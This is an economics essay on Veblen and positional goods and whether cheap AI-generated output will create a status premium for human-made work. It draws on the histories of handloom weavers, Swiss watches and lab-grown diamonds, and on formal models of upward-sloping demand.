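# Veblen Goods, Positional Consumption and the Demand for Human-Made Products in an Age of Cheap AI Output

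## What are Veblen goods and positional goods?

A Veblen good is one that people buy more of when its price rises, because the high price itself gives the owner status. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. Veblen goods are named after the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who described in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) how people use spending to show their wealth. The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in the 1970s. Both ideas have come back into discussion because of generative AI, which generates text, images or music from a short written request. It produces, at almost no cost, work that until recently took a trained person hours or days. Some buyers still pay more for human-made work, and it is unclear how much of the extra money is for status.

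### Wealth, leisure and waste

Veblen argued that people go on accumulating property long after they have enough to live on mainly because they want to rank above the people they compare themselves with, a motive he called emulation. Most economists of his day thought people wanted more comfort. Veblen called the ranking an "invidious comparison", a term he used without reproach to mean a rating of people by their worth. Someone who gets richer soon gets used to the new level and judges their wealth from there. Because people want a higher rank, "no general increase of the community's wealth" can satisfy them. If every household on a street doubles its income, their order stays the same. Veblen allowed that people also want comfort, security and power.

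Neighbours cannot see a fortune, though, and Veblen insisted that "esteem is awarded only on evidence". One way to show wealth is to be seen not working. Veblen called this conspicuous leisure, and by leisure he meant any non-productive use of time, including busy pursuits such as hunting and race-horses. Since other people don't see most of a person's free time, a person of leisure needs some lasting proof of it. For Veblen, that proof was accomplishments that take years to acquire and earn nothing, such as dead languages, correct spelling, syntax, domestic music and good manners. People may have first taken these up for other reasons, but they lasted as marks of rank because someone who worked all day had no time to learn them.

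Conspicuous consumption is the same display made with goods. People spend to show others that they can afford it. In Veblen's account, a rich man eats and drinks the best, gives expensive presents, and holds feasts where his rivals help him consume more than he could alone. His wife and liveried servants also consume on his behalf. Each class bases its standard of decency on how the class just above it lives, so the habit reaches households that can barely afford it.

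Leisure wastes time and effort, consumption wastes goods, and Veblen thought this waste made them good evidence of wealth. Everybody has to buy bread, so an onlooker learns nothing about a person's means from seeing them buy a loaf. Spending is evidence of wealth only if a poorer person could not match it, and a poorer person is least able to match spending on things nobody needs. Veblen wrote of conspicuous spending that "in order to be reputable it must be wasteful." He used "waste" as a technical term for spending that does not serve human life or well-being on the whole, however much the buyer enjoys it, and did not mean that the buyer was foolish. He also thought that nearly every article combines use and waste. A silver table service, for example, is wasteful but still good for eating with.

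Whether leisure or goods display wealth better depends on who is watching. In a village, where people know each other's affairs, the two work about equally well. In a city, people want to impress strangers who see them only briefly and can judge only by what is visible, so goods work better. Veblen's example was journeymen printers, who had a reputation for spending freely on drink and on treating each other. They earned decent wages, could find work in almost any town and moved constantly, so they kept meeting new workmates. Veblen attributed their spending at least partly to moving so often, not to weak character.

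Much of the book is speculative history, with "predatory" and "barbarian" stages of culture that Veblen asserted more than he documented. His argument about waste does not depend on that history, but it has a more serious problem, which is that it is hard to test. Veblen held that buyers often do not know they are paying for status. Starched linen comes to feel like a necessity, and people "interpret as aesthetic or intellectual a difference which in substance is pecuniary only". He also thought that people dislike obvious waste, an aversion he traced to an "instinct of workmanship", so that even a showy purchase needs some respectable purpose. A buyer's sincere statement that a handmade object is more beautiful is therefore not evidence for or against his theory. Testing it requires seeing whether her choice changes when the price changes, or when other people get the same thing.

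### Goods that depend on what others own

Hirsch approached rivalry from the supply side. His *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) divides the economy into positional and material parts. The positional economy, in the definition his son Donald Hirsch quotes in *Note Biografiche*, covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or spoiled by crowding when more people use them. The material economy covers everything whose supply can keep growing with productivity. Factories can make a refrigerator for every household, but higher productivity can't give every household the house with the best view or every child a place in the top tenth of the class.

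The American economist Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, kept Hirsch's term but defined it by how people value goods rather than by supply. He asks the reader to choose between two worlds. In one, you live in a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet; in the other, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the 3,000-square-foot house. He then offers a choice between four weeks of holiday a year when others get six and two weeks when others get one, and most people take the four weeks. Frank concludes that housing is a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one, but adds that the difference is one of degree, since people also care somewhat about the absolute size of their house and about how much holiday others get.

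People don't have to spend money on hypothetical choices, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would pay, but they illustrate the idea of a positional good well. A house is worth less to its owner when every neighbour has one as good, whereas reading glasses are worth just as much when every neighbour has a pair. Frank points out that vanity need not be the reason, because a family that falls behind its community's spending on housing may have to send its children to worse schools. He expects a kind of arms race in which each family's bigger house raises the standard for the next, and everybody ends up with too much house and too little time off.

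A good can be scarce in Hirsch's sense without its value depending on what others have, as it does in Frank's. For example, patients compete for a good dentist's limited hours, but a filling is worth no less to a patient because a neighbor has one too. Below, "positional" is used in Frank's sense, meaning that a good's value to its owner depends on how much others have.

### Three claims about human-made work

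Suppose a studio sells portraits made from photographs. A painter spends two weeks on the $900 version. For the $30 version, an AI model generates a picture in the same style, and a machine prints it on the same kind of canvas with raised brushwork. Nobody can tell the two apart from across a room.

Ruth orders a painted portrait of her mother. Her willingness to pay, the most she would give, is $900 for the painted version and $30 for a printed one, so having a person make it is worth $870 to her. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) calls the extra amount that buyers pay for human work over a comparable AI version a human-provenance premium. Human provenance means that a particular person, not a machine, made the product or performed the service. Ruth likes to think that somebody looked closely at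 her mother's face for two weeks. Her premium has nothing to do with status, since she hangs the picture in her bedroom, where no visitor goes, and would not mind if every house in town had one.

Omar also pays $900, partly because he enjoys being the only person he knows with a hand-painted portrait. If ten of his friends ordered one, he would pay only $300 for another. Economists call it a snob effect when one buyer's demand falls because more other people own the good, and this effect makes the portrait a positional good for Omar. He still responds to price in the ordinary way. If the studio raised its fee to $1,200 while the number of owners stayed the same, he wouldn't buy one, and he would gladly take a discount.

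Celia wants her guests to know that her portrait was expensive. She wouldn't buy one at $900, because most of her guests could afford that, but she commissions one at $9,000. This is a Veblen effect, in which a higher price increases the quantity demanded because the price itself confers status. If the town has enough buyers like Celia that the studio sells more portraits after raising its fee, the hand-painted portrait is a Veblen good.

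Most expensive goods sell less when their price rises, so they are not Veblen goods, although people often call them that. Even a good that sells more after a price rise may not be a Veblen good. A customer may be more inclined to hire a portrait painter who raises her fee because they take the fee as a sign of skill, not because they want to impress guests. A Veblen good also need not be made by a person. If a fashionable studio charged $9,000 for an AI portrait and everyone knew the price, a buyer who wanted to impress guests might choose it over a painted one.

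So a human-provenance premium can exist without any dependence on what others own, and that dependence can exist without a Veblen effect. For painters the differences matter a great deal. If most customers are like Ruth, new painters can enter the trade without making anybody's portrait worth less to its owner. With customers like Omar, every sale takes something away from the earlier ones, and the premium lasts only while hand-painted portraits stay uncommon. A painter with customers like Celia who cuts the fee to attract more business will lose the business already there. (When demand can actually slope upwards in this way is a question for formal models, and the conditions turn out to be fairly narrow.)

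These claims are easy to confuse. In their abstract, McGurk and Khachaturov predict "Veblen-good premiums" for verified human work, which combines Ruth's case with Celia's. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they distinguish the premium from the Veblen effect. There they say that nobody has yet systematically documented upward-sloping demand for human-made goods, and they treat it as a prediction. The studies they cite show people paying more for work with a human label, which is Ruth's case. Omar's case has some experimental support too. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas reports that bidders paid more for an art print when few copies existed, and that the increase was larger for human-made prints than for AI-generated ones.

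### What cheap AI output does to old signals

A status signal is a visible choice that reveals wealth or taste because others would find it too expensive or too much work to copy. Visitors who saw a portrait over the fireplace used to be able to infer that the owner had paid a painter. Readers of a well-written letter could infer that the writer had been to school and had spent time on it, and Veblen listed correct spelling and syntax among the proofs of leisure. Anyone can now use AI to get a similar portrait or letter for almost nothing. Once people know this, they can no longer draw the old conclusions, so even an owner who did pay a painter or a writer who did labour over every sentence loses the signal.

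Digital copying had already made existing works cheap to reproduce before generative AI. Donald Hirsch observed that any creative output reducible to data could travel round the world at zero marginal cost, meaning that one more copy cost nothing. He gave the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put its course materials online for everyone but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education, where places remained scarce. Someone who wanted a new poem, or a picture of their own mother, still had to find a person to make it. Generative AI has removed most of that cost too.

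The best measurements of what follows come from hiring. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that an employer who cannot observe ability directly can infer it from something that takes effort to produce. On Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for jobs that employers post, Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that an employer may get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that proposals tailored to the job signalled ability before the wide use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but that the signal broke down afterwards.

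*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform when it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

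These employers wanted to know who would do the job well, not who was rich, so the result bears on status only by analogy. But the inference that failed, from a polished product to the effort behind it, is of the same kind. It may also be relevant that the employers then turned from the text to each applicant's record of past work, which a letter-writing tool does not improve.

Buyers of pictures and prose might similarly shift their attention from how a work looks to who made it. McGurk and Khachaturov expect this, and argue that once synthetic output is abundant, anything that credibly shows the absence of AI becomes "positional by construction". But human provenance alone is not scarce, since anyone with a pencil can make a bad drawing in five minutes. Skilled labour and the attention of a particular painter are scarce, but scarcity alone does not make something positional. A dentist's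 hours are scarce too, and people don't get fillings to show them off. For human work to become positional, buyers also have to care how many others have it, as Omar does and Ruth does not. Industrial machinery put makers of household goods in much the same position more than a century ago, when Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made one that served just as well.

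## What happened to handmade goods when machines made cheap ones?

Veblen priced a hand-wrought silver spoon at ten to twenty dollars and a machine-made aluminium one at ten to twenty cents, and thought the cheap spoon was usually better for eating. He accepted that buyers feel they choose silver for its beauty, but noted that it cost about a hundred times as much as aluminium without being much lovelier in grain or colour. If close inspection showed that a supposedly hand-wrought spoon was a clever imitation, he argued, its value to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would drop at once by "some eighty or ninety per cent, or even more". He also thought that people would hardly value a cheap spoon more for looking like silver, even if only its lighter weight gave it away, as long as anybody could get one for next to nothing. Veblen concluded that much of the extra pleasure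 in the costly spoon is "our sense of costliness masquerading under the name of beauty".

The eighty or ninety per cent is a guess, since Veblen ran no test. His two prices don't measure the premium for handwork, because the spoons also differ in metal. He mentioned a machine-made silver spoon, which would have been the right comparison, but gave no price for it. The imagined discovery is more useful, since the spoon looks the same before and after, but status isn't the only possible explanation for the reaction. Ruth, who keeps her mother's portrait in the bedroom, would be just as upset to learn that a machine had printed it.

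### Flaws that mark costly work

Veblen also argued that people come to find handwork beautiful because it costs more. A machine usually follows a design more exactly than a person can, so small departures from the design are the signs of handwork. People who can afford handwork learn to recognise these signs and then to like them. The flaws have to stay within limits, because bungled work looks cheap and perfect work looks machine-made, which is also cheap. Veblen noted that people who had not learned to look for such flaws often preferred the machine product because it was so perfect.

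Veblen gives the example of candles. When candles were the cheapest light available, well-bred people did not find them especially pleasant. Thirty years later, when they could choose oil, gas or electric light, they found candlelight softer and put candles on the dinner table. Candles gave the same light in both periods, so either the people or what they compared candles with must have changed. A desire for status would explain the new preference, but so would contrast, since a flame looks softer when compared with an electric bulb.

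Veblen applied the same argument to the English critic John Ruskin and the designer William Morris, who campaigned for a return to handicraft. He called their taste an "exaltation of the defective" and thought it could not have arisen until the more perfect goods became the cheaper ones. Morris spent his last years printing books at his Kelmscott Press. Veblen described them as modern books with obsolete spelling, set in heavy black-letter type and bound in limp vellum with thongs. They cost more than ordinary books and were harder to read. The best came out in limited editions, which Veblen saw as a rough guarantee that a book was scarce and therefore costly.

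Veblen did not deny that handmade books like Morris's could be beautiful, or that people enjoy skilled work for its own sake. He claimed that tastes arise for other reasons, but that a feature stays in favour in the long run only if it is also expensive. This makes the theory hard to use for prediction, because a craft must appeal to people for some other reason before its cost can help it. Veblen was also writing about buyers, and did not ask how many printers could earn a living from such books. In most hand trades in the nineteenth century, very few people could earn a living from work of this kind.

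### Handloom weavers

Cotton weaving is the best-documented case. In the 1780s British factories began to spin cotton yarn very cheaply, but people still had to weave it by hand, so the first effect was to make hand weaving more valuable. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) estimates that the number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's.

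Weavers' high pay also gave mill owners a reason to replace them with machines. William Horrocks patented a power loom in 1802 that passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. Mill owners could still profit from it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women at lower wages. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver mind two looms. In Allen's cost model, the loom was profitable only because hand weavers had become so expensive. At pre-boom wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, which engineers did not reach until about 1820.

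| Year | Handloom weavers in Britain | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

*Estimates from Allen.*

Weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts a weaver's average weekly pay at 240 old pence in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 how much food weavers' pay could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, a week's income bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers had reason to exaggerate because they were asking Parliament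 for help, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that witnesses with no sympathy for them gave the same account.

Power looms can't fully explain this fall. They wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, when weekly pay had already dropped by more than half. Weaving was easy to learn and a family could do it at home with little equipment, so people kept entering the trade as its pay declined. Crowding probably started the fall, and the power loom then made recovery impossible. Few weavers could leave, because cotton factories were not growing fast enough to hire them and no other industry nearby was booming. Acemoglu and Johnson report that there were still 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, so the number of weavers was a poor guide to the health of the trade.

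These figures contain no evidence that buyers of ordinary cotton cloth would pay more because a person had woven it at home. Hand weaving later acquired some charm, consistent with Veblen's theory, but by then the trade had gone. Handlooms became what Allen calls "play things for the artsy-craftsy middle class".

### Mechanical watches

Swiss watchmaking is the usual counterexample. Even a cheap quartz watch, which keeps time with a battery-driven vibrating crystal, is more accurate than an expensive mechanical one. Donzé (2011), in *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market*, reports that employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Exports fell from 84.4 million watches and movements (the working mechanisms) in 1974 to about 31 million a year in 1982–1984. In the first half of the 1980s, Japan overtook Switzerland in the value of the watches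 it made.

Quartz was one of several causes of the Swiss industry's decline. Japanese firms had already been taking sales with good mass-produced mechanical watches. The Seiko Museum, run by one of those firms, also lists the rising Swiss franc and the higher costs that followed the oil shock. According to estimates it cites, Switzerland had more than 1,600 watch companies in 1970 and fewer than 600 by the mid-1980s. Quartz wiped out the cheapest mechanical watches. Europa Star's *Debunking the quartz crisis*, an article in a watch-trade magazine, notes that expensive ones kept some of their buyers through the 1980s and that makers such as Blancpain and IWC were growing again by 1983, the industry's worst year.

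The Swiss watch industry's export revenue recovered much more than its employment. Exports averaged $1.69 billion a year in 1981–1985 and had reached $11.5 billion by 2009, according to Donzé's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation. They were worth 25.6 billion Swiss francs in 2025, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* (2026). But the number of watches kept falling, to 14.6 million in 2025, less than half the volume of the worst years of the crisis. Swissinfo reported that the industry employed 64,807 people in September 2025, about twice the low point and a little under three-quarters of the 1970 figure. Exports fell 0.7% in the first half of 2026 and employment was still slipping, according to the Federation's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* (2026).

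Mechanical watches bring in most of the money. The averages below come from dividing value by units in the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025).

| Swiss wristwatch exports | Units (millions) | Value (billion francs) | Average export price (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, 2018 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 2,170 |
| Mechanical, 2024 | 5.4 | 21.2 | 3,950 |
| Electronic, 2018 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 220 |
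| Electronic, 2024 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 360 |

In 2024, an exported mechanical watch cost about eleven times as much as an electronic one. The number of mechanical watches exported fell by 29% over six years while their average price rose by 82%, so the figures don't show people buying more because the price went up, even though Swiss watches are often cited as Veblen goods. The figures don't rule this out for particular models, since the average also rises when makers sell fewer cheap watches. The price of electronic watches rose by more than 60% over the same period, so part of the increase was not specific to mechanical watches.

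It is also doubtful how far buyers were paying for handwork. Donzé credits the recovery mostly to reorganised production and to marketing. The Swatch Group concentrated the making of movements in one company, automated it, and moved some other work to Asia. Brands such as Omega and Longines stopped making their own movements in the mid-1980s and focused on selling watches. Popular accounts credit the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, but Donzé found that exports of non-metal watches, most of them Swatches, equalled only about 16% of the group's sales in 1985–1990 and less than 10% after 1999.

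The "Swiss Made" label on a watch guarantees where it was made, but not that it was made by hand. The head of the watch federation explains the label's conditions in *Swiss Made remains strong selling point internationally*, on the Swiss government's SME portal. At least 60% of production costs must arise in Switzerland, the movement must be Swiss, and the final assembly and inspection must happen there. A highly automated Swiss factory could meet all of these conditions. The watch trade is therefore good evidence that an obsolete technology can command a high price when it comes with a famous name, but weaker evidence that buyers will pay for human labour.

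### Laboratory-grown diamonds

Unlike a quartz watch, which is a different machine from a mechanical one, a laboratory-grown diamond is the same substance as a mined diamond. Producers grow one in a few weeks, either under high pressure or from a carbon-rich gas. A jeweller can't tell the two apart by eye, although specialist instruments can. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond.

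In the mid-2010s laboratory-grown diamonds sold for only about 10 to 20% less than comparable mined ones. Then more producers entered the market. In 2018 De Beers, the mining company that once controlled most of the world's diamond supply, began selling laboratory diamonds under the name Lightbox at $800 a carat, far below its rivals' prices. When it announced in 2025 that it would close Lightbox, it said that wholesale prices of laboratory diamonds had fallen by about 90% since the launch. By the end of 2024 a one-carat laboratory diamond cost American shoppers less than $1,000, while a mined one cost $4,000 to $5,000. Mined diamonds had also lost at least a quarter of their value since peaking in 2022.

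The premium for a mined stone grew in dollars because the alternative became so cheap, even as sellers of mined diamonds got less for each one. The same could happen with human-made work. Suppose the AI version of Ruth's portrait had cost $300 and then fell to $30. If the painter still charged $900 but had fewer customers, the premium for the painted one would still rise by $270. When AI makes the alternative almost free, the size of the human-provenance premium is a poor measure of how human makers are doing.

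The number of remaining buyers matters more. Wedding-industry surveys suggest that by 2024 about half of American couples who bought an engagement ring chose a laboratory-grown diamond, so a large share of the market stopped paying for origin within a decade. Some of the fall in mined-diamond prices had other causes, such as weak demand in China. Couples who still choose a mined stone may do so for status, resale value, or the appeal of a billion-year-old crystal. If status were the main reason, the appeal should weaken as onlookers learn that a large stone may have cost less than a thousand dollars, unless the owner tells them it was mined.

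The diamond case is a limited guide to human-made work because nobody makes a mined diamond. Buyers value its geological origin and rarity, and miners and cutters are rarely part of its appeal. The case does show that an origin nobody can see is enough to support a price difference. It is unclear whether buyers who care about the person behind a portrait would keep that preference longer than buyers who care that a stone came from the ground.

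### Price per item and the number of makers

A trade can survive on fewer sales if each sale pays for more work. Switzerland exported about 18 million watches and movements in 2024, or roughly 270 for each person employed in the industry, down from more than 900 in the early 1970s. The comparison is rough, because some of today's employees do marketing and some parts come from abroad, but the industry now supports about three-quarters of its old workforce on about a fifth of its old volume. Handloom weavers could not do the same, because customers bought cloth by the yard and would not have paid three times as much for calico that took three times as long to weave.

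The watch industry also exports 95% of what it makes, so a small country can keep tens of thousands of people in work by supplying wealthy buyers around the world. The illustrators and copywriters whose work AI can now imitate cannot all follow the same route, because there are far more of them and they would be competing for the same wealthy buyers. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly warn that the premium they predict may be high for each item and still support few livelihoods.

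They also admit that the history of artisans runs against their prediction. Factories mostly did not make handwork more valuable, and in many trades they drove down hand workers' earnings. Their answer is that factories competed on what goods do, whereas generative AI also competes on what goods mean, in areas where buyers already care who the author is. This seems right for some work, such as novels, because people know who wrote their favourites but did not know who wove their shirt cloth. It is much less convincing for stock photographs, product descriptions or background music, which look much more like calico because most buyers never knew the maker's name.

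AI also undermines the marks of handwork that Veblen relied on. Irregular lines could identify handwork because the machines of his time made regular ones, but an image generator can produce uneven brushstrokes as easily as smooth ones. A trained eye could still tell Veblen's handmade spoon from a machine-made imitation. Diamond dealers can test stones with instruments, and watch buyers can check serial numbers and rely on a brand with a reputation to lose, but a short piece of text carries no physical trace of who wrote it.

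Illustrators also have much less time than the weavers had to find other work or a different kind of customer, because a client can switch to an image generator in an afternoon. Power looms took from 1812 to 1845 to go from weaving 1% of British cotton cloth to 95%, because mill owners had to put up buildings and engineers had to make the looms faster.

Unlike most makers, Swiss watch groups and De Beers were also large firms that could cut production, close product lines and advertise heavily to persuade buyers that origin mattered. The weavers worked at home for merchants who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid them by the piece. A freelance writer who bids for jobs on an online platform is much closer to the weavers' position.

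## When does a higher price increase demand?

Swiss watchmakers raised their average export price and sold fewer watches, as sellers of most goods would expect. A Veblen good sells more when its price rises. Celia turned down a portrait at $900 and commissioned one at $9,000, but other buyers may respond differently, so her choice alone doesn't show whether the painter's total sales would rise. The economist Harvey Leibenstein made an early attempt to fit buyers like Celia into ordinary demand theory in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand* (1950).

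### Leibenstein's three effects

Textbook demand theory assumes that each person decides independently how much to buy at a given price, so market demand is the sum of everyone's purchases. Leibenstein dropped this assumption and separated functional demand, which comes from the qualities of the good itself, from demand that depends on what other people buy or think.

The bandwagon effect is a rise in one buyer's demand because other people own the good. The snob effect is the reverse, and it makes Omar lose interest when his friends order portraits. Suppose a painter cuts her fee and 20 new customers order. With a bandwagon effect, those orders might attract five more people, and those five might attract one more. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009) note in *Bandwagons and Market Demand* that Leibenstein derived the limit to this process from buyers' incomes. With a snob effect, eight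 of the old customers might drop out, so the fee cut adds only 12 sales. Sales could not end up lower than before the cut, because portraits would then be rarer and the snobs would have no reason to leave. Sales respond more to price with a bandwagon effect and less with a snob effect, but a higher fee loses customers in both cases.

In Leibenstein's Veblen effect, the price itself affects demand. According to Knowt's *Study Notes on Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in Consumer Demand Theory*, he distinguished the real price, which the buyer pays, from the conspicuous price, which other people think the buyer paid. Buyers would like to pay little while others think they paid a lot.

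In an invented example, the number of portraits sold is Q = 100 − 2P + 3E, where P is the price buyers pay and E is the price others believe they paid. Sales fall by two for each extra dollar in P and rise by three for each extra dollar in E.

| Price paid (P) | Price others believe (E) | Portraits sold (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 120 |
| $30 | $30 | 130 |
| $20 | $30 | 150 |

When everyone knows the true price, P and E are equal and the equation reduces to Q = 100 + P. Publicly raising the price from $20 to $30 increases sales from 120 to 130. If the studio lists the portrait at $30 but secretly charges $20, it sells 150, because buyers save $10 while their guests still believe they paid $30. If it announces the discount, it sells only 120.

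This happens only because each dollar in E gains three sales, while each dollar in P loses two. If each dollar in E gained one sale, the equation would be Q = 100 − 2P + E, and a public price rise from $20 to $30 would cut sales from 80 to 70. Buyers would still care what their guests think, but the portrait would not be a Veblen good. Evidence that people want status is therefore not enough to show that demand slopes upwards.

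The equation is also weak as an explanation because it assumes that buyers like a high E. Bagwell and Bernheim (1992), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, objected to models built this way. They pointed out that Veblen's consumers want status and take no pleasure in being overcharged. A theory should start from the wish for status and work out whether high prices follow.

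### Why signalling is not enough

Suppose looking rich gives every household in a town 1 unit of satisfaction. A poorer household loses 0.02 units by giving up a dollar, because it would have spent the dollar on something it needs, while a richer household loses only 0.005. To look rich, the poorer household will pay at most 1 ÷ 0.02 = $50 extra, and the richer one at most 1 ÷ 0.005 = $200. If a hand-painted portrait costs between $50 and $200 more than a print, only richer households will pay the premium, so visitors can conclude that anyone who owns one is rich, even if the portrait is no better than the print.

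A higher price need not increase demand, even though a cheap portrait proves nothing about its owner, because a lower price also lets more people buy. Suppose the town has 100 richer and 400 poorer households, and the status from a portrait equals the chance that its owner is rich. At a premium of $40, a portrait costs a poorer household 0.8 units. That is less than the 1 unit the status is worth while every owner is rich, so some poorer households buy. Each of these purchases makes a portrait weaker evidence of wealth. They stop when 25 poorer households have bought, because 100 of the 125 owners are then rich and the status is worth exactly 0.8.

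| Premium | Richer buyers | Poorer buyers | Total sales | Chance that an owner is rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| $100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| $40 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 80% |
| $25 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| $20 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 40% |

When a painter lowers the price of portraits, each one becomes a worse signal, but the painter still sells more of them. The signal weakens only because more people are buying, so the weaker signal can slow the growth in sales but cannot reverse it.

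Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *Conspicuous Consumption and the Existence of Upward Sloping Demand Curves*, proved a more general version. In their model, a good's only use is to show where its owner ranks in income, and onlookers can see only whether a person owns it. Only people above some income buy it. The good's status value is the difference between how highly onlookers rate the average owner and the average non-owner. Corneo and Jeanne call buyers snobbish when this difference shrinks as more people buy, and show that demand then always slopes downwards. They note that marketing textbooks teach the reverse, explaining "prestige pricing" by the wish to stand out.

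For demand to slope upwards, the good must become more valuable to each buyer as more people own it, which Corneo and Jeanne call conformism. Conformists mainly fear being taken for poor. If one household in ten owns a smart car, visitors learn little from not seeing one, but if nine in ten do, a household without one looks poor and will pay a lot to avoid that.

Conformism also has to be strong enough to outweigh the ordinary effect of price. Corneo and Jeanne give a formula for a case in which it is. With some values, 4% of people buy at one price and 25% buy at a price more than twice as high. But depending on how many owners people expect, the formula also allows 69% to buy at the lower price and 44% at the higher one, which is ordinary downward-sloping demand. A seller who raised the price would gain customers only if people also came to expect more owners, and would otherwise lose them.

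*Conspicuous Consumption and Sophisticated Thinking* models a market with a single seller and finds that a higher price can increase demand among snobs, who prefer goods that fewer people buy. This happens only when the market also contains followers, who like what others buy. Laboratory tests supported the prediction. The higher price probably drives followers away, which makes the good more attractive to snobs. Total demand may still fall, because the seller may lose more followers than it gains snobs.

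### Paying more for the same thing

Corneo and Jeanne assume that each person buys at most one item. Someone who can buy several can also show wealth by buying more. Celia could spend $9,000 on one portrait or on ten at $900 each, and guests who know the fees would see that she spent the same amount either way. Ten portraits look like the better bargain. Bagwell and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, examined when anyone would choose the overpriced item instead.

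Whether a higher price increases demand depends on a condition called single crossing. It holds when an extra dollar of visible spending reduces a poorer household's satisfaction more than a richer one's, however much each has already spent. The name comes from a graph of visible consumption against status. Each household has curves that join the combinations it likes equally well, and if the poorer household's curves are always steeper, one of its curves can cross one of the richer household's only once. When the condition holds, richer households can deter imitators by buying more, which also gives them more goods for their money. Nobody has to overpay, so Veblen effects do not ordinarily arise.

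Veblen effects can appear when single crossing fails, and in a 1992 paper Bagwell and Bernheim gave bankruptcy as a reason it might. A household buys a yacht before it knows its income. If the income turns out to be low, the household declares bankruptcy, keeps the yacht and falls back on a guaranteed minimum of everything else. A poorer household that has already spent heavily will probably go bankrupt anyway, so it loses little by spending another dollar on the yacht, because its creditors bear the loss. Beyond a certain level of spending, an extra dollar therefore hurts a richer household more than a poorer one.

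Richer households do best to spend the amount at which the poorer household's sacrifice exceeds theirs by the most. If that money bought many yachts, poorer households would still copy the rich, so they accept fewer yachts at a higher price, until copying is no longer worthwhile. Budget brands then sell at marginal cost, while luxury brands sell for more although they are no better. A rival cannot win customers by undercutting a luxury brand, because a cheaper product would not keep imitators out, so luxury firms keep making profits even though anyone can enter the market.

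Even in this model, a luxury brand's sales rise with its price only up to a point. Suppose richer households want eight units at an average of $100 each, and the budget brand costs $20. A luxury brand that charges $60 loses these customers to one that charges $100. At $180, they would buy four luxury units and four budget ones, which also comes to $800, so the luxury brand would sell half as many units as at $100. Bagwell and Bernheim use "Veblen effect" to mean that buyers get more satisfaction from a good that costs more, which is a looser test than requiring sales to rise.

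The price also has to be public. If a firm gave secret discounts, every customer would want one, and the high price would stop being evidence of wealth. Bagwell and Bernheim suggest that manufacturers avoid secret discounts by selling through dealers at a known wholesale price, or by protecting a reputation for not discounting.

### What this means for a human-made label

A human-made label could serve the same purpose as the luxury brand name. A painted portrait and an AI print that look alike from across a room are close to the model's two identical goods, except that buyers like Ruth value the painter's work for its own sake. If that were the only reason to buy, a higher fee would just lose customers. Celia's reason matters only if guests see the label and know roughly what the portrait cost. Guests can learn the cost if the painter publishes a fee. If the painter negotiates privately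 with each customer, they need some other way to know what such portraits usually cost.

The premium must also be more than poorer buyers can pay. Almost anyone can afford an extra $5 for a hand-lettered birthday card, so the card may show its sender's taste but is weak evidence of their wealth.

A rich customer must then prefer paying more for the same work to buying more or better work. This condition is hard for a painter to meet, because the customer can order a bigger canvas or hire someone more famous. But few people want many portraits of the same person, so buying more is less attractive for portraits than the model assumes, which makes the condition a little easier to meet.

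McGurk and Khachaturov expect a human label to get its status from scarcity. If it does, buyers are snobbish in Corneo and Jeanne's sense and demand should slope downwards, which conflicts with McGurk and Khachaturov's "Veblen-good premiums". Upward-sloping demand would be easier to explain if human work became the normal thing to have. If most couples hired a person to write and sing at their wedding, using AI might make a couple look poor, and couples might pay more for a singer than they would have when live singers were unusual. Such a market could support many more singers than one that depends on rarity.

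### An experiment that could detect a Veblen effect

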